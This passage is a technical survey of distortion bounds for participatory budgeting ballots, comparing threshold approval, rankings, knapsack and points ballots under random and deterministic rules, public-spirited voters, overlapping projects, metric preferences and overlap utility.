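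The difficulty is that all voters face the same threshold, and the city holds only one vote. It sees the ticks for one threshold and never the average. On a long list, most thresholds between 0 and 1 would also be too high for anybody to tick much. Benadè and colleagues therefore draw from a ladder of thresholds that double from one rung to the next: 1/m, 2/m, 4/m and so on up to 1/2. That gives log m rungs, each with the same chance. If each project costs the whole budget, the city funds the project with the most ticks, and the argument runs like this:

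1. Take the best project, X, and sort the voters into bands by how much they value it, with one band between each rung and the next. Utilities within a band differ by a factor of two at most.
2. Suppose the draw lands on a certain rung. The winner has at least as many ticks as X, and so at least as many as X has voters in the band above that rung. Each tick is worth at least the rung's value. The winner's welfare is therefore at least half of what X would have earned from that band.
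3. Each rung comes up with a chance of 1/log m. Averaged over the draw, the winner's welfare is at least 1/(2 log m) of what X earns from all the bands together.

Utilities below 1/m fall below the lowest level, and the rule handles them by using the lottery that ignores the ballots some of the time. The distortion is then of order log m.

In the earlier example with four projects, the ladder has two thresholds, at 25 and 50 of each voter's 100 points. The neighbourhood lost 38% of the welfare at 25 points and at most 7% at 50. An organiser who tosses a coin to choose the threshold, and another to break the tie at 50 points, gets an expected welfare of 256 out of 324, a loss of 21%. The organiser doesn't need to know which threshold suits the neighbourhood.

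When costs vary, Benadè and colleagues randomly draw a cost bucket as well as the rung, and fund the most-ticked projects in that bucket. Both draws have to be right, and each has about log m possibilities, so the distortion rises to order log² m. Yuan and Tang drop the buckets and choose the affordable set of projects with the most ticks in total. Finding that set is an ordinary knapsack problem. This lowers the distortion to order log m for any costs.

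Their printed proof has a gap because its ladder stops at 1/m. Many tiny utilities can add up across a large set of funded projects, but the proof treats the set as if it held only one project. Benadè and colleagues fix this by extending the ladder down to 1/m², which doubles the number of rungs but leaves the order at log m.

No way of drawing a shared threshold can do much better. Benadè and colleagues divide the range from 1/m to 1 into roughly log m/log log m bands, with the top of each band 2 log m times its bottom. However the threshold is drawn, it falls in at least one of these bands with probability at most about log log m/log m. Suppose log m projects have values in that band, and one is worth about log m times as much as each of the others. If the threshold falls outside the band, the ballots don't distinguish these projects, and the city picks the best one with probability 1/log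 m. The distortion is therefore at least of order log m/log log m, even when every project costs the whole budget.

Benadè and colleagues define distortion here as the average of the welfare ratios over all thresholds, but their proof bounds the best welfare divided by the average welfare, which is never larger than the average ratio. Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh (2018), in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections*, use the second definition and report, after contact with Benadè's team, that the bounds appear to hold under it.

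Bhaskar and colleagues also avoided the lower bound by drawing a separate threshold for each voter. Each voter's task stays the same, but the randomness in the thresholds now averages out across the electorate. The number of ticks a project receives becomes an unbiased estimate of its welfare, and the distortion approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. With enough voters, the method works even if each person answers only one yes-or-no question about one project.

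For ten projects, the theorem guarantees 90% of the best welfare only with about 41 million voters. In practice, the estimates would be accurate with far fewer. With 42,860 voters, as in Gdańsk in 2025, the standard error of a project's average utility would be at most 0.0024, while the average utility across ten projects is 0.1. It might be harder to explain to residents why their neighbours had a different question on the ballot.

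### What the bounds can and cannot separate

The table gives the bounds for rules that may use chance when there are m projects. All the lower bounds come from lists in which each project costs the whole budget.

| Ballot | Distortion is at least | At most, for any costs | At most, if each project costs the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ballot | m | m | m |
| k-approval, k fixed | m/(k + 1) | m | m |
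| Knapsack | m/6 | m | m |
| Ranking by value | √m/3 | order √m log m | order √m |
| Ranking by value for money | √m/3 | order √m log m | order √m |
| Threshold approval, fixed threshold | order √m | m | 2√m |
| Threshold approval, one random threshold for all | order log m/log log m | order log² m (Benadè and colleagues), order log m (Yuan and Tang) | order log m |
| Exact normalised points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

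In the abstract of the journal version, Benadè and colleagues call threshold approval "qualitatively superior". These theorems support that claim only when the threshold is random. A city that asked residents every year to tick each project worth at least 100 of their 1,000 imaginary points would be using a fixed threshold, and would face the same lower bound of order √m as a city that used rankings. The other formats also had no chance to benefit from a randomized question. Drawing the k in k-approval at random would still not get below order √m, because a ranking already contains the answer for every k.

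The orders of growth also leave out constants that matter at realistic sizes. For 16 projects, m, √m log m and log² m all equal 16. For 138 projects, the length of Warsaw's city-wide list in 2023, the explicit guarantee for rankings by value is 4√m(1 + log m), or about 381. Benadè and colleagues' guarantee for random thresholds is 2 + 16 log² m, or about 810. Both are worse than the 138 that a city could guarantee with a lottery that ignores the ballots. Yuan and Tang's rule with the longer ladder improves on that lottery, with a guarantee of about 57, but this still allows a loss of 98%.

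These large numbers are for rules designed to make a proof work. The distortion-minimising rule for the same ballots may do far better, but the theorems don't show how much better. For a list of 138 projects, they place the distortion of rankings by value between about 4 and 138, and that of a random threshold between little more than 1 and 57. These ranges overlap from about 4 to 57, so the proofs alone don't show that threshold approval has lower distortion for a list of that size.

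If voters give exact points that accurately report their normalised utilities, the rule only has to solve a knapsack problem, and Bhaskar and colleagues note that known algorithms can do this to any desired accuracy. If voters instead sort projects of equal cost into grades, using log m thresholds at once, Latifian and colleagues show that the distortion is at most 4. For 138 projects, that means eight thresholds and nine grades.

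Benadè and colleagues leave points out of their comparison because the whole approach assumes that people struggle to put numbers on their preferences. Boutilier and colleagues cite behavioural economists who support this, and argue that most people find it considerably easier to rank alternatives. The objection partly applies to threshold approval too. To decide whether a playground deserves 100 of 1,000 points, a voter has to weigh it against everything else on the list, which is most of the effort of filling in a points ballot.

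## The worst case when the rule must be deterministic

Benadè and colleagues talked to officials in several cities and found them hesitant to use voting rules that involve chance. Bedaywi, Flanigan and colleagues, in *The Distortion of Public-Spirited Participatory Budgeting*, note that the rules in use are typically deterministic.

The worst case is much worse when the rule can't use chance. A city with no ballots at all can still get 1/m of the best welfare on average by funding a random project. If it must use a deterministic rule and the rule picks the playground, every resident may turn out to care only about the library, which the city can no longer afford, and welfare is then zero. The distortion is therefore unbounded, meaning that the welfare ratio has no upper limit. A deterministic rule can guarantee some welfare only if the ballots are enough to establish that some affordable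 set has value for enough voters, and several common ballot types are not.

### First place in a ranking

When voters rank the m projects by value, each voter's first choice is worth at least 1/m to them, because their utilities sum to 1. With n voters, some project comes first on at least n/m ballots. The rule of Benadè and colleagues funds that project, which yields a welfare of at least n/m². No set can be worth more than n, so the best set's welfare is at most m² times what the rule achieves, whatever the projects cost. Spending any leftover money can only add welfare.

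Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues proved in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* that no deterministic rule does better than the order of m². To see why, suppose there are ten projects that each cost the whole budget, and 900 voters in nine groups of 100. Each group ranks a different project first, and all the voters rank the tenth project, X, second.

- If the city funds X, the voters may value only their first choices, and X is worth nothing.
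- If the city funds one group's favourite, that group may value all ten projects at 0.1 each, while the other 800 voters split their utility equally between their own favourite and X. The funded project is then worth 10 and X is worth 410, a ratio of 41.

For m projects the same election gives a ratio of m(m − 2)/2 + 1.

First place in a ranking by value for money is much weaker evidence, because a project can rank first just by being cheap. Suppose the budget is 100,000 dollars, a bench costs 100 dollars, and a library and every other project cost 100,000 each. All voters rank the bench first and the library second. If the city funds anything except the bench, the voters may have wanted only the bench. If it funds the bench, they may value the bench at 0.001 and the library at 0.999, which still puts the bench slightly ahead per dollar. The library would then have given them 999 times as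 much value, and with a one-dollar bench the ratio would be 99,999. Benadè and colleagues use this construction to show that the distortion is unbounded.

The result depends on costs that shrink towards zero. If there are m projects and the cheapest costs a share c of the budget, the project a voter ranks first must be worth at least c/m to them, and funding the project with the most first places keeps the ratio to at most m²/c. That bound is finite but can still be very large. The playground in Siedlce cost about 233 times as much as the hedgehog houses, so residents who ranked the hedgehog houses first by value for money could have valued the playground up to 233 times as highly.

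When the rule could use chance, the two kinds of ranking had the same order of distortion. Chance helps because a coin toss between the bench and the library gives, on average, at least half of the best possible welfare in either case.

### A threshold of 100 points or 112

For threshold approval, the worst case depends on the threshold the organiser sets. With ten projects and the imaginary 1,000 points, a threshold of 100 points means every voter must tick at least one project, because ten projects can't all get fewer than 100 points out of 1,000. Some project therefore has ticks from at least a tenth of the voters, and each tick is worth at least a tenth of that voter's total utility. For m projects and a threshold of 1/m of a voter's total utility, the ratio is again at most m².

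If the threshold is 112 points, a voter who values nine projects at 111⅑ points each and the tenth at zero hands in a blank ballot. If every voter has these same values, the ballots give the city no information, and it may choose the one project that nobody values. Benadè and colleagues use this argument to prove that the distortion is unbounded whenever the threshold exceeds 1/(m − 1).

The guarantee weakens gradually between these two thresholds. At a threshold of 105 points, a voter with a blank ballot has given fewer than 945 points to any nine projects, so the remaining project must have more than 55. Any project the rule picks is therefore worth something to that voter. At 111 points, this minimum falls to 1 point.

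Rey and Maly's survey lists fixed-threshold approval under deterministic rules as "Unbounded". A note to the table explains that the decision maker chooses the threshold arbitrarily, so the entry covers bad thresholds as well as good ones. But an organiser can avoid the bad ones without knowing anything about utilities, by setting the threshold at 1/m, where m is the number of projects. A comparison that uses this threshold is fairer.

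That threshold has to change with the number of projects. A threshold of 100 points works for ten projects but gives no guarantee for twelve. Warsaw's list of 138 projects would need a threshold of about seven points, and residents are unlikely to know whether a bench deserves seven points or six.

Even at 1/m, the bound can't fall below the order of m² when some projects are large and others small. Suppose five of the ten projects cost the whole budget each and five cost a fifth each. Each of five groups of 200 voters ticks a different large project and nothing else. The small projects may be worthless, so the city has to fund a large one. Its 200 supporters may value it at barely more than 0.1 each, for a welfare of about 20. But if all 1,000 voters value each small project at just under 0.1, funding the five small ones would have produced a welfare of about 500, or 25 times as much.

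When every project costs the whole budget, the same threshold does better. Suppose the most-ticked project has p ticks. It is worth at least p/m, and every other project is worth at most p + (n − p)/m. Since p is at least n/m, the ratio is at most 2m − 1. For ten projects this bound is 19, whereas every deterministic rule had a ratio of at least 41 with the rankings above.

### Ticks that hide the favourite

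If a k-approval ballot gives voters two or more ticks, a voter may tick a project that is worth nothing to them. Benadè and colleagues don't work out this case, but the distortion is unbounded. Suppose every project costs the whole budget and all voters tick the same k projects. The city can fund only one project, and all the value may lie in another of the k.

A voter with a single tick names a favourite, so the bound of m² for rankings applies again. Bedaywi and colleagues prove the same difference between one tick and several in a model where voters also weigh other people's interests. Judged by the worst case, Warsaw should cut its ten city-wide ticks to one, although k-approval with several ticks loses little welfare in experiments with human subjects.

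A knapsack ballot guarantees a minimum value only for the whole set of ticked projects. A voter's favourite project is worth at least 1/m and fits within the budget on its own, so the set they tick, which is their best affordable one, must also be worth at least 1/m. Benadè and colleagues therefore fund the exact set that the most voters submitted. There are 2^m possible sets, so at least n/2^m voters submitted that one, and the ratio is at most m·2^m, or 10,240 for ten projects.

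The lower bound is nearly as bad. Suppose each of the m projects costs 2/m of the budget, so the city can afford half of them, and the voters are spread evenly over all sets of that size. With ten projects, there are 252 sets of five, and each of 252 voters submits a different one. The city funds one of these sets, S. Each of the other 251 voters has ticked at least one project outside S and may value that project alone. S is then worth at most 1 in total, while the five projects outside S are worth 251 and would also have fit within the budget. The number of half-size sets grows in proportion to 2^m/√m, and so does the distortion.

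The funded set in this election overlaps with almost every ballot, but a voter who got four of their five chosen projects may have cared only about the fifth.

### How much the bounds can tell a city

The last column of the table converts the ratios from these elections into efficiency losses for ten projects. These are the worst-case losses under the best deterministic rule.

| Ballot | Distortion is at least | At most | Worst-case loss with ten projects is at least |
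|---|---|---|---|
| No ballot | unbounded | unbounded | 100% |
| k-approval, k of 2 or more | unbounded | unbounded | 100% |
| Ranking by value for money | unbounded | unbounded | 100%, if costs can be arbitrarily small |
| Threshold approval, above 1/(m − 1) | unbounded | unbounded | 100% |
| Knapsack | order 2^m/√m | m·2^m | 99.6% |
| Ranking by value | order m² | m² | 98% |
| Threshold approval, at 1/m | order m² | m² | 96% |
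| Exact normalised points | 1 | 1 | 0% |

With ten projects, the losses in the table under an exponential bound and a quadratic one differ by less than four percentage points of welfare. Every ballot in the table except exact points can lead to a severe loss, and the theorems mostly rank the ballots by how close to total that loss can be. Caragiannis and colleagues also study regret, which subtracts the welfare of the chosen set from the best possible welfare instead of dividing one by the other. In their empirical tests, rules based on regret were more compelling than rules based on distortion.

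The bad cases are more useful as a diagnosis, since each one depends on specific information missing from the ballots. The k-approval case works because the ballots don't show which of the ticked projects is a voter's favourite. If voters also put a star next to their favourite, the city could fund the project with the most stars and restore the guarantee of m². The value-for-money case would no longer work if voters also said whether they preferred the bench or the library regardless of cost.

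The bounds are close to useless as forecasts of what a city will lose. The knapsack theorem needs at least as many voters as there are half-size sets. Benadè and colleagues defend this requirement by noting that real elections have far more voters than projects. Real elections can meet it with ten projects, but twenty projects form 184,756 half-size sets, more than four times the number of people who voted in Gdańsk in 2025. The loss can still be large with fewer voters, because n voters who all submit different half-size sets can produce a ratio of n − 1. Ballots that varied wouldn't be unusual when there are many projects to choose from.

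A loss of 99.6% requires strange utilities, with nearly every voter caring about only one project, which the city left out. Suppose instead that each of the 252 voters cares about one project picked at random from their own ballot. The chance that all 251 voters whose ballots differ from S care about projects outside S is about one in 10⁸². On average, S would be worth 126 and the best set about 144, so a city that picked S blindly would lose about 12%. If 100 voters cast each ballot, the expected loss would fall below 2%. Real preferences aren't random picks either, but the calculation shows that the 99.6% comes far more from the choice of utilities than from the ballots.

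A city can get a more relevant guarantee by computing the worst case for the ballots its residents cast. In the neighbourhood with four projects, the worst-case ratio was 2.33 for rankings by value, compared with a general bound of 16. It was 1.69 for rankings by value for money, which have no general bound. Benadè and colleagues ran this calculation on samples from Boston's 2016 vote, which had ten projects. With 500 voters, it took less than five minutes for rankings by value and for threshold approval.

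## How the bounds move when the assumptions change

The bounds so far rest on four assumptions about voters: they submit only a ranking or a set of approvals, with no numbers attached; they consider only their own benefit; they value a set of projects at the sum of its parts; and their utilities sum to 1 but can otherwise follow any pattern. Researchers have changed each assumption. The work on public spirit and overlapping projects covers budgets in which projects have costs. The work on extra numbers and distances mostly concerns single-winner elections, which correspond to budgets in which every project costs the whole budget.

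### Adding a few numbers to a ranking

In *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) start from rankings by value and let the organiser ask each voter a few questions. The organiser can ask either what one option is worth to the voter (a value query) or whether one option is worth at least, say, three times as much as another (a comparison query). Their rules are deterministic, and with value queries the utilities don't have to sum to 1.

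In the simplest scheme, voters put a value on each of their top t options, and the option with the highest total wins. The welfare ratio is then at most 1 + (m − 1)/t, for these reasons:

1. Let X be the best option. The values that voters reported for X add up to no more than the winner's total.
2. A voter who reported no value for X ranks it below all t options that he or she did value. X is therefore worth no more to that voter than the average of the t answers.
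3. The unreported part of X's welfare is thus at most 1/t of all the answers about the other m − 1 options, and none of those options has a higher total than the winner.

With ten options, asking each voter one question limits the ratio to 10, and asking three limits it to 4. Without questions, rankings allow ratios of order m², and even that bound holds only if utilities are normalised. In the neighbourhood with five voters, ranking projects by value lost 38% of the welfare. If each voter also put a value on their top two projects, D would total 160, B 104 and A 90, and the neighbourhood would fund B and D, the best affordable set.

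When the list is long, the organiser doesn't need to ask about every option, because values fall as one goes down a voter's ranking. The organiser can find the last option worth at least half as much as the favourite by asking about the middle of the list, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, which takes about log m questions for m options. The rule then treats every option between the favourite and that last one as if it were worth the same as the last one. Repeating the search with other fractions gives a closer estimate of the voter's values.

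| Value queries per voter | Distortion at most |
|---|---|
| none | order m², with normalised utilities |
| t | 1 + (m − 1)/t |
| order log m | order √m |
| order k log m | order m^(1/(k+1)) |
| order log² m | a constant |

A deterministic rule that asks about log m questions matches the best randomized rule that uses only rankings. The orders of growth stay the same if each answer is within a constant factor of the truth, which partly meets the objection that people can't put exact numbers on their preferences. The last row is of little use for short lists, though. With ten options, log² m is about 11, and ten questions would reveal every value.

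The bounds so far assume a single winner, and even the simplest one fails when projects have different costs. The earlier list had five large projects that each cost the whole budget and five small ones that each cost a fifth of it. If each of five equal groups values a different large project at 1 and ranks the small ones next, the ratio can still reach 25 with one question per voter, whereas the limit for a single winner would be 10. For several winners, the closest result is by Latifian and colleagues, whose ratio for grading equally expensive projects is at most 4.

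Mandal and colleagues drop the assumption that the city already has the rankings. They count everything a voter reports, in bits, and ask how low distortion can go for a ballot of a given size. Under their rule, voters list their top few options and place each one in a rough band of value. In the shortest version, with 100 options, voters name a favourite and say whether it is worth more than a tenth of their total utility. The extra bit for that second answer lowers the distortion of deterministic rules for m options from order m² to order m√m. If voters instead place every option in one of about log m bands, distortion is constant. That ballot takes order m log log m bits, whereas a full ranking takes order m log m bits and can't get distortion below order √m, even if the rule is randomized.

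A year later, Mandal and colleagues determined how many bits per voter are needed to achieve a distortion of d. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number is m/d if the question is fixed in advance and m/d³ if the organiser draws it at random. A random question needs about a hundredth as many bits for a distortion of 10, but this advantage disappears as the distortion approaches 1. Randomness in the counting rule, which made a large difference with rankings, makes little difference when the fixed question is well chosen.

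The plain formats keep the same order under these results, but adding a handful of rough numbers to rankings closes much of their gap with points, at least when there is one winner. A city could also put the harder questions to a sample of residents. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) proves that, if the city can fund projects in part, the best budget for a large enough random panel comes close, on average, to the best budget for all residents.

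### Voters who weigh the common good

Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, suppose that people vote partly for the good of others. Each voter has a level of public spirit, γ, between 0 and 1, and judges a project by

(1 − γ) × the voter's own utility + γ × the average utility of all voters.

Bedaywi and colleagues extend this model to budgets. They drop the assumption that everyone's utilities sum to the same total, because public projects may well matter more to poorer residents than to richer ones.

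Suppose projects a and b each cost the whole budget, and no voter has any public spirit. Half the voters get a utility of 1 from a and 0 from b, while the other half get 0 from a and X from b. The rankings split evenly however large X is, so the city may fund a and, when X is large, lose almost all the possible welfare. Now suppose every voter has a public spirit γ of 0.1. The supporters of a then value it at 0.95 and value b at 0.05X. Once X is above 19, every voter ranks b first, and the city can tell from the rankings that it should fund b.

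If a majority ranks a above b, then b has at most 2/γ − 1 times the welfare of a, where γ is the lowest level of public spirit among the voters. The voters in that majority put some weight on b's average utility and still prefer a, so either they get a lot from a themselves or a has high average utility, and both raise a's welfare.

For a single winner, this limits distortion to a constant, however many options there are. The Copeland rule picks the option that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons, and its distortion is at most (2/γ − 1)². When γ is 0.1, the bound is 361, which is a weak guarantee.

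Budgets are harder because even when voters agree, their rankings don't show how much more they value one project than another. Suppose a swimming pool costs the whole budget, nine benches cost a ninth each, and everyone ranks the pool first. If the city funds the benches, they may be worthless. If it funds the pool, each bench may have been worth nearly as much as the pool, so the nine together would have given almost nine times the welfare. Public spirit can't help, since the voters already agree. The distortion of rankings by value therefore grows at least in proportion to m, the number of projects.

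The table gives the orders of growth for deterministic rules. The lower bounds come from Bedaywi and colleagues' published paper, and some of the upper bounds come from its earlier, longer version.

| Ballot | Distortion is at least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by value | m/γ | m/γ² |
| Ranking by value for money | unbounded | unbounded |
| 1-approval | m²/γ | m²/γ |
| k-approval, k of 2 or more | unbounded | unbounded |
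| Knapsack | m/γ | m³/γ² |
| Threshold approval | m, for any threshold | m²/γ, at a threshold of 1/m |

Knapsack ballots gain the most, with their worst-case welfare loss falling from exponential growth to m³ at most. In the earlier bad case with 252 different ballots, nearly all the value lay in the five projects that the city left out. If the voters had given the average even a little weight, 251 of them would have ticked those five.

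The guarantee for value-for-money rankings doesn't improve, because the voters in the bad case with the bench and the library already had the same preferences. Rankings by value still have the best guarantee among deterministic rules, though the bounds don't rule out knapsack or threshold ballots matching it.

The comparison between ballot types changes more when the rule may use chance. For a fixed γ, the distortion of both kinds of ranking ballot falls from order √m log m to order log m. The rule in the proof again draws one cost group, then uses a lottery that often picks either the best project in the group or one that a majority prefers to it. Knapsack ballots stay at order m unless γ is close to 1. The bad cases for threshold approval still apply, because every voter in them has the same utilities. A fixed threshold still has distortion of at least order √m, which is now worse than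 rankings. A random threshold still has at least order log m/log log m, so it can no longer be much better than rankings. The advantage that Benadè and colleagues found for threshold approval therefore depends on voters being selfish.

Voters must be very public-spirited for this guarantee to be useful on a real list of projects. For 138 projects, the explicit bound for rankings by value is 36 × (2/γ − 1). This is lower than the bound of 138 for choosing a project at random only if every voter gives the average resident's utility a weight γ above 41%. The theorem as stated fails if even one voter is selfish, although Bedaywi and colleagues also prove a version that weakens gradually as the number of selfish voters grows. The model also assumes that voters know how much each project is worth to everyone else. Bedaywi and colleagues don't claim that voters are reliably public-spirited, but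 they cite research suggesting that public discussion before the vote encourages it.

For deterministic rules, Bedaywi and colleagues get past the barrier of order m with a new ballot, on which voters rank whole affordable sets of projects. A voter who can compare the pool with all nine benches at once settles the question that the ordinary ranking left open. With 100 projects, the organiser would do the following:

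1. Sort the projects that cost at most a tenth of the budget into no more than ten affordable sets.
2. Sort the dearer projects into affordable sets in any way.
3. Have voters rank all these sets, and fund the Copeland winner.

The best affordable set gets at least half its welfare from either its cheap projects or its expensive ones. Its cheap projects fall in at most ten of the sets on the ballot, and it has fewer than ten expensive projects. Some set on the ballot therefore has at least a twentieth of the best possible welfare. With m projects, voters rank at most m sets, and the distortion is of order √m/γ².

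With a second round of voting, the distortion can fall to order log m. Voters first rank single projects, then rank sets of projects that the organiser builds from those rankings. If they rank enough sets, the distortion falls to a constant. The number of sets needed could be very large in theory, but in 1,244 real elections from Pabulib, a public database of participatory budgeting votes, it was usually far smaller than the number of projects.

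### Projects that partly replace each other

Additive utility counts both of the deckchair projects in Jasień, Gdańsk, in full. Yuan and Tang replace it with submodular utility, under which a project adds less to a set the more projects the set already contains. Curvature, c, measures how strong this effect can be. Whatever else the city funds, a project keeps at least a share 1 − c of the value it would have on its own. If c is 0, utility is additive. If c is 1, a project can lose all its value. (The paper's introduction describes the scale the other way round, but its definition and theorems use it this way.)

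Suppose a resident of Jasień would value one project, with deckchairs, hammocks and benches, at 40 on its own, a second set of deckchairs at 30, and some street trees at 20. With the first project in place, the second set of deckchairs would add only 6, a fifth of its value alone, so c is at least 0.8. A ranking by value puts both deckchair projects ahead of the trees. In a ranking by marginal value, the voter picks the best project first, then the one that would add most to those already picked, and so on. The trees would add more than 6, so they move up to second place.

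In Yuan and Tang's version of both rankings, the organiser draws one cost group at random and voters rank only the projects in it. This saves voters effort, and for rankings by marginal value it also helps the proof. If voters ranked the whole list, a low place might mean only that a project resembles something in another group, and the ranking wouldn't show how much the project was worth on its own.

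Both rankings have distortion of at most order √m log m/(1 − c), and threshold approval with a random threshold has at most order log m/(1 − c). The factor 1/(1 − c) has a different source for each type of ballot. With rankings, a voter values the whole list at 1, but the projects' separate values can sum to as much as 1/(1 − c) because of the overlap. The fourth project in a ranking by value can therefore be worth up to 1/(4(1 − c)), compared with at most 1/4 in the additive proof. With threshold approval, the rule adds up ticks as if the projects were independent, but the funded set may deliver only a share 1 − c of that sum.

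At c = 0, these bounds are the same as those given earlier for additive utility. They include Yuan and Tang's improvement from log² m to log m for threshold approval, which is unrelated to overlap and still requires the longer sequence of thresholds.

Since both bounds grow by the same factor, threshold approval still has a better guarantee than rankings for any fixed c below 1. But both guarantees soon become too weak to be useful. With 138 projects, the guarantee for threshold approval is about 57/(1 − c), which is worse than that of picking a project at random once c passes 0.59. Curvature also depends on the worst pair of projects on the list. If even one resident would get nothing from a second set of deckchairs, c is 1 and the theorems give no guarantee, even if all the other projects are independent.

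Mandal and colleagues study the choice of k options of equal cost, which covers one case with c = 1. They count only each voter's favourite among the k winners, as if all the options were complete substitutes. A distortion of d then requires about m/(kd) bits with a fixed question and m/(kd³) with a random one, so fewer bits are needed as k rises.

Yuan and Tang don't analyse knapsack ballots, on which voters choose a whole set of projects. A city that counts ticks on these ballots may fund two overlapping deckchair projects even if each voter picks only one, because half the voters may tick one and half the other. Submodular utility also leaves out projects that make each other more valuable.

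### Utilities that come from distances

The bad cases for normalised utilities depend on odd combinations, such as voters who barely care about their favourite alongside others who care about nothing else. Many of these combinations are impossible in a model where voters and options are points in a space, such as a map or a range of political opinions. Distance measures how bad an option is for a voter, and voters rank the nearest option first. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the total distance to the chosen option to the smallest possible total.

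Suppose a city will build one library, at site a or site b, which are a kilometre apart. Half the voters live midway between the sites and rank a first, and the other half live at b. The average distance to the library is 0.75 kilometres if the city picks a and 0.25 if it picks b. The ratio is 3, the same as in the earlier example with two projects and normalised utilities.

With two options, a majority vote can't do worse than that. Let D be the distance between the sites, and suppose at least half the voters prefer site a.

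- Every voter who prefers a lives at least D/2 from b. The total distance to b is therefore at least nD/4 for n voters.
- Choosing a instead of b adds at most D for each voter who prefers b, and nothing for the others. That is at most nD/2 in total, or twice the smallest possible total for b.

The total for a is therefore at most three times the total for b. Under normalised utilities, the supporters of a may hardly care which option wins. Here they can be indifferent only if they live some way from both sites, and then b isn't a perfect choice either.

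The bound of 3 holds for any number of options. Anshelevich and colleagues trace how researchers lowered the bound for deterministic rules with rankings from 5 to 4.236 and then to 3, which is the best possible. Picking a random voter's favourite lowers the ratio only to just under 3, and *Metric Distortion in Peer Selection* (2025) cites elections in which no lottery can get below about 2.11.

Distortion is much higher when ballots carry less information. If voters rank only their top k options, the distortion of deterministic rules is of order m/k. A k-approval ballot can't do better, because it leaves out the order. When voters tick whatever they find acceptable and the option with the most ticks wins, the distortion is unbounded. Rankings therefore do much better than ticks in this model. Turnout matters as well. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) proves that a deterministic rule can't guarantee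 a ratio of 3 for n voters with fewer than n/2 bits in total, because the voters who said nothing might all prefer an option that lost.

Knowing how strongly voters hold their preferences lowers the constant. In *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019), voters also report, with one bit, whether a preference is strong. With two options, this lowers the ratio from 3 to 1.83, and knowing exact strengths would lower it to √2, or about 1.41. With more than two options, the paper lowered the bound from 4.236 to 3.35, but a later result achieves 3 with rankings alone. Knowing exact strengths gives a bound of 2, which is still lower.

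Abbaszadeh and colleagues study the ballot on which voters mark a strong preference with a second symbol. Suppose a mark means that the next option is at least twice as far away. If every voter's first mark comes right after the second choice, their rule has a ratio of at most 2.5. If it comes after the fourth choice, their formula gives 2.86. With ten options and no restriction on where the marks fall, no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 2.88. These figures assume that voters use the mark whenever it applies. If marking is voluntary, the bound is 3 again, because voters might omit every mark.

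None of these results covers a list of projects with different costs. Part of the difficulty is that total distance works as a measure only when the number of winners is fixed. If we added up each voter's distance to every funded project, funding nothing would give a total of zero, the best possible score. Committees of a fixed size avoid this problem, and *Metric Distortion in Peer Selection* cites a ratio of about 7/3 for committees when voters and candidates lie on a line and each voter's distances to the committee members are added together.

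A budget that the city can divide in any proportions also fits the model, since each division is a point. In *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017), random pairs of voters bargain over the division, and each pair falls back on a given division if it can't agree. The distortion is at most 4/3, compared with 2 for adopting a random voter's preferred division. That setting has no ballots to compare, and the city divides the money among spending categories instead of choosing projects that it must fund in full or not at all.

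## Theory that reads utility off the ballot, and the incentive to vote honestly

Knapsack ballots performed poorly in the distortion theorems. Yet Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues proved in *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* that counting these ballots maximises social welfare and gives no single voter a reason to lie. Both sets of proofs are sound, but they use different definitions of a voter's utility.

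### Overlap utility

Where research on distortion treats a ballot as partial evidence of a voter's utilities, Goel and colleagues define utility by how closely the city's spending matches the voter's own favourite budget, which an honest knapsack ballot states in full. If the voter would spend v on a project and the city spends w, the project contributes the smaller of the two amounts:

overlap utility = sum over projects of min(v, w)

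A voter's utility here is the amount of money the city spends as the voter proposed. A voter who wanted 5,000 dollars for trees gets 5,000 units of utility if the city spends that much on them, and still 5,000 if it spends twice as much.

In an example adapted from the paper, a city has 10,000 dollars and can fund projects in part. The figures are in thousands of dollars.

| | Street lights (up to 5) | Trees (up to 5) | Library repairs (up to 10) | Overlap utility |
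|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter's proposal | 4 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Second voter's proposal | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Third voter's proposal | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| City's budget | 3 | 5 | 2 | total 21 |

The city decides what to fund by counting votes for each thousand dollars separately. The first three thousand for lights have two votes each and the fourth has one. Each of the five thousand for trees has two votes. The first thousand for the library has three votes, the second has two, and the other eight have one each. Exactly ten of these units have at least two votes, and the city funds those.

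With single dollars in place of thousands, the proof that this maximises welfare takes three steps:

1. A ballot gives one vote to each dollar in the voter's proposal, starting with each project's first dollar.
2. A voter's overlap utility is the number of funded dollars that have his or her vote. Welfare is therefore the total number of votes for the funded dollars.
3. The city has B dollars to spend, so it gets the highest total by funding the B dollars with the most votes.

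A project's fifth dollar never has more votes than its fourth, so with suitable tie-breaking the city never funds the fifth without the fourth.

### Why an honest ballot is the best reply

Suppose a voter supports a dollar j outside their favourite budget and leaves out a dollar k that belongs to it. Correcting the ballot by moving the vote from j to k changes at most one funded dollar. If j loses funding, the voter loses nothing, because j was worth nothing to them. If k gains funding, the voter gains one unit, and the dollar it replaces was worth at most one unit. The correction therefore can't hurt the voter, who can repeat it until the whole ballot is honest.

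Other ways of combining the same proposals lack this property. If the city averaged them, it would spend 2.33, 3.33 and 4.33 thousand, and the second voter's overlap utility would be 7.67. This voter could raise it to 8.33 by proposing 5, 5 and 0 instead of the honest 3, 5 and 2.

The theorem covers voters who act alone. Another of the paper's examples has a budget of 2 dollars and four voters. Two of them want to spend both dollars on project a, the third wants one dollar each for b and c, and the fourth wants one each for d and e. Honest ballots fund a and leave the last two voters with nothing. If those two both vote for b and d instead, the two dollars for a, the dollar for b and the dollar for d tie at two votes each. If the tie-break favours b and d, each of them gains one unit of utility, while total welfare falls from 4 to 2.

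Whether voters have an incentive to vote honestly also depends on how utility is defined. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more possible outcomes and no limits on what voters may want, the only deterministic rules under which no voter can gain by misreporting are essentially dictatorships. Overlap utility avoids this result because it limits what voters may want, with each dollar worth either one unit to a voter or nothing.

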